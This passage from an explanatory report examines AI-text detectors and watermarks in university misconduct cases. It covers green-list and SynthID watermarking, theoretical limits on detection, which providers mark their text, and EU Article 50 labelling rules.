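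Some of the stated reasons for dropping detectors are out of date. Mashabane quotes an AI consultant who says detectors are structurally unreliable because they measure perplexity. Pangram does not use perplexity. But universities that dropped Turnitin's detector had little recent independent evidence that it was as good as Pangram.

### A score as evidence of misconduct

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that a detector score cannot meet the standard of proof in misconduct cases, the balance of probabilities, under which an accusation must be more likely true than false. This claim is hard to defend arithmetically for the best detectors. If Pangram's false-positive rate on student essays is anywhere near the rate Desai and colleagues measured, an essay it flags very probably contains AI prose, even in a class where few students use AI.

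The argument is stronger when applied to the accused student than to the average one. An error rate describes a collection of texts, and errors may be concentrated in particular kinds of writing, as they were in the Stanford study of non-native writers. A student with an unusual style could therefore face a far higher than average risk of being wrongly flagged on every essay. The student also has no source to check the score against.

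Even a correct flag indicates only that a model produced or reworked the wording. The accusation is usually that the student broke a rule, which depends on what help the course allowed and whose ideas the essay contains. Desai and colleagues treat prose and ideas as separate questions because either can come from a model without the other. Turnitin's vice-president for AI told Times Higher Education that a detection should start a conversation between teacher and student.

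General-purpose models can give reasons for their verdicts, but the reasons may be poor. In about a tenth of its explanations for human-written texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated AI writing tools. When it used the same reasoning on texts that a model had written from human ideas, it classified the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 80% overall.

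It is also hard to confirm a score after the fact. According to *Heads we win, tails you lose*, teachers risk confirmation bias if they see a flag and then look for telltale phrases, try a second detector or compare the student's earlier work. This bias would also weaken the human review at Chaka's university if the reviewers know the score when they read the essay. Records of how the student worked are less open to this objection because they are made before anyone suspects the student. Karr and colleagues recommend drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work. Hao notes that typing records from computer-based exams can help distinguish composing from copying, because people tend to pause, backtrack and revise much more when they compose than when they transcribe a finished text.

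## Watermarking compared with detection

Watermarking gives software a more definite signal to look for than style or predictability. The company that runs the model hides a statistical pattern in the words as the model generates them, and a program with the right key can later test for that pattern.

### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that changes only the step at which the model picks its next word (strictly, its next token):

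1. A fixed rule turns the preceding word into a number.
2. That number seeds a random split of the model's whole vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The same preceding word always produces the same split.
3. The program adds a small bonus to the scores of all green words, and the model then picks as usual.

The bonus affects the choice of word when several words would do equally well. After "Barack", the word "Obama" is so much more likely than the alternatives that a bonus for other words has almost no effect. A simpler version of the scheme banned red words outright, which could leave a model unable to finish the name.

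To test a text, the checker repeats the first two steps for each word and counts how many words are green. It needs the rule but not the model. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use green words about as often as chance predicts, so the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green words in the text, T is the number of words checked, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. The denominator is the standard deviation of G, so z is how many standard deviations G is above the expected count.

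In a 200-word text with a green list that covers half the vocabulary (T = 200, γ = 0.5), the expected number of green words by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 140 green words has a z of about 5.7, a score that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million texts. A text with 104 has a z of about 0.6, and roughly three in ten human-written texts would score at least that high.

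Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the cut-off at z = 4, which gives about three false positives per 100,000 texts. At that rate, the checker would most likely flag none of the 9,000 honest essays in the earlier example. In one test, a small model wrote 200-token passages from news prompts. The average passage had about 160 green tokens, and the checker caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing text it had memorised.

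The calculation assumes that whether one word is green is independent of the others, and repetition violates this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written essay about Obama gains a green word every time it mentions his full name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once, or making the split depend on more than one preceding word.

### SynthID-Text

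A bonus for green words slightly distorts the model's writing. A second type of watermark avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness the model uses to pick among plausible words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Li Xiang, a statistician who worked on OpenAI's watermark, gave Fan Xiaoli a simplified example of watermarking in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the two words remain equally likely, so a reader sees nothing unusual. Someone with the key knows which word it favors at each choice and can add up the evidence over a whole text.

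*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses words by tournament. The model draws several candidate words according to its normal probabilities, so very unlikely words rarely enter the tournament. The key and the few preceding words give each candidate a pseudo-random score, and the candidates meet in pairs, with the higher scorer advancing, until one is left. The checker recomputes the scores of the words in a text and looks for an average higher than chance would give.

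Google tested the method on live Gemini traffic by serving a watermarked model to some users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for the ordinary model. The trial covered about 20 million responses, according to Nature Asia. This is strong evidence that the watermark does not noticeably harm quality, but user ratings don't measure how much text a checker would detect after students have edited it.

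Google DeepMind released the code for SynthID, its text watermarking tool, in October 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Checking Gemini's text also requires Google's key, so outsiders cannot do it with the code alone. By August 2026 Google was marking most of its AI-generated text with SynthID, according to Information Age, and Anthropic had chosen a version of the same method for Claude.

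### The theoretical limit on detection

Chaka's review repeats the claim that reliable detection is becoming mathematically impossible. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) gave a formal version of this claim in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, deriving an upper limit on any detector's performance from the distance, d, between human and AI text. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that an AI text does. It is 0 if people and models produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if their texts never overlap.

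The share of AI texts that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the distance d. If d is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Averaging this limit over all possible false-positive rates gives an upper limit on the detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

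AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

For d = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. As models imitate people more closely, d shrinks and even the best possible detector gets worse.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the distance grows with the amount of text. Suppose people pick the first of two synonyms half the time and a model picks it 70% of the time. A single choice is weak evidence, since d is only 0.2. But over 100 independent choices, a cut-off of about 60 uses of the first synonym would misclassify only around 2% of human texts and 2% of model texts. They prove that d approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, unless the two sources are identical.

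The two results are compatible. The first limits what a detector can do with a given amount of text, and the second shows how much a detector gains from more text. But a teacher usually has only one essay, and its words are not independent of each other. Several essays from the same student help only if they are all human-written or all AI-generated.

Current models are also far from the limit. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of the AI texts with no false positives, which implies a distance of about 0.97 for the texts in that test. The impossibility argument will therefore apply only if future models write prose that is much harder to tell from a person's.

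A watermark would still work then, because it is a deliberately added difference. The text with 140 green words out of 200 has the same 70% lean as the model in the synonym example, but here the provider created it and only someone with the key can measure it. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their ceiling can be close to 1 for a watermarked model.

### What a watermark would add in a misconduct case

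The strongest argument for watermarks is that testers can calculate their false-positive rate, whereas they have to measure a detector's rate on each kind of writing. With a well-designed watermark, a person who writes without AI has the same small chance of a match whether their vocabulary is plain or rich, so the mechanism that led detectors to flag TOEFL essays does not apply. Students who pick up the style of the AI prose they read are no more likely to produce a match either.

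A watermark checker's false-positive rate depends on its cut-off. OpenAI reported results for its watermark, textGrain, at a false-positive target of 1%. On psychology texts, the checker caught about 80% of 200-token passages (around 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Testers in 2026 measured false-positive rates well below 1% for the best detectors. A stricter cut-off would lower the watermark checker's rate but also make it miss more watermarked text, though longer essays would make up for some of that loss. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91–95% for the company's own watermark at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

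Each company's watermark key needs its own test, so false positives add up as they do when several detectors are used. A university that checked every essay for five watermarks, with a 1% false positive rate for each, would wrongly flag almost 5% of human-written essays.

The biggest weakness of watermarking is coverage, because only cooperating providers add a watermark and each checker recognises only its own company's mark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, can leave the watermark out because they control the step at which the model picks words. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence about whether a student used AI, whereas a detector such as Pangram is at least designed to recognise text from any model.

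A watermark also works only where the model has more than one suitable word to choose from. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. Mathematics, code and short answers carry much less signal than a long discursive essay. Heavy rewriting, translation or mixing with other text also weakens the signal, so watermarks, like detectors, are less reliable against students who set out to deceive.

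A watermark also does not show what kind of help a student had. According to Anthropic, a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. A text that Claude only proofread may contain too few of its words for the mark to be detected. A checker cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. So although the calculation treats native and non-native writers the same, students who draft in their first language and have a model translate the result will submit marked work more often than other students, even where the course allows translation.

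An accused student would also find the result hard to contest, because only the holder of the key can run the test and, as ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out, nobody else can confirm the outcome. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to establish from the outside whether Claude Fable 5.1 had a watermark. A published test found nothing in ten initial configurations. A redesigned test asked the model to copy long numbers that differed only in the last digit and then choose one of four fruits. Fable's choice shifted with the digit far more than the choices of two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked.

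But Fable had refused many requests, and more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of the same size. Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models, and one of them then developed a similar shift, which supports the watermark explanation. A researcher with thousands of responses could not settle the question, so a student with one essay has no chance of checking the company's verdict.

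### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had a working text watermark well before it used one. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes the company's two reasons for caution in 2024, that bad actors could easily get around the watermark and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

Internal documents also suggest a commercial reason for OpenAI's hesitation to release its watermark. According to a Wall Street Journal report on the documents, summarised by Willison (2024), a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found four-to-one support worldwide for a detection tool. But DailyAI's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* reports that nearly a third of ChatGPT users said such a tool would put them off. According to The Decoder, insiders called the watermark 99.9% effective on long enough text, but this figure is hard to interpret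 without a false-positive rate.

If only one company watermarks its text, its users have a reason to switch to a competitor. A law that covers every provider removes much of that disadvantage. OpenAI changed course after the European Union had such a law, and announced textGrain on 5 October 2026. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

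### What EU law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way that makes it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026).

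The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the legal duty. About 190 organisations had signed by August, including Anthropic. Under the code, images and other files need both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Texts under 200 tokens are exempt.

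Providers must also offer a free way to check for their marks. Because text watermarks are less reliable, the code lets companies restrict text checkers to verified expert users. PPC Land lists regulators, journalists and independent researchers among these users but does not mention schools. Where companies may charge other users, they must give educational institutions and certain other bodies free access without volume limits. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their checking systems interoperable, for example through a shared checker, which could spare users from trying each company's tool in turn.

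None of this requires a student to label an essay. Article 50(4) requires people to disclose AI-generated text only if they use AI professionally and publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, they do not have to disclose it if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Other jurisdictions have weaker or different requirements. California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text, and the United States has no federal requirement, according to CEPA. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) describes China's national standard, which requires visible labels on AI text. These labels may be lost when someone copies the text into an essay.

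### Which chatbots mark text, and who can check

In December 2026, Claude has the widest documented watermarking coverage of the big chatbots. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that watermark their text worldwide, including older ones to which the company has added the watermark since August. Gemini's text carries SynthID. ChatGPT's text has no watermark by default for users outside the EU. For users in the EU, OpenAI planned to mark eligible text within weeks of its October announcement. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on in any country.

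Teachers have no public tool for checking whether an essay contains a Claude or ChatGPT watermark. OpenAI offers a public tool for images and audio, but restricts its text checker to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic's checker is in private preview, and universities can apply because educational organisations are eligible. However, it covers only Claude, and Anthropic says a positive result is not conclusive. Essays that students outside the EU write with ChatGPT usually have no watermark.
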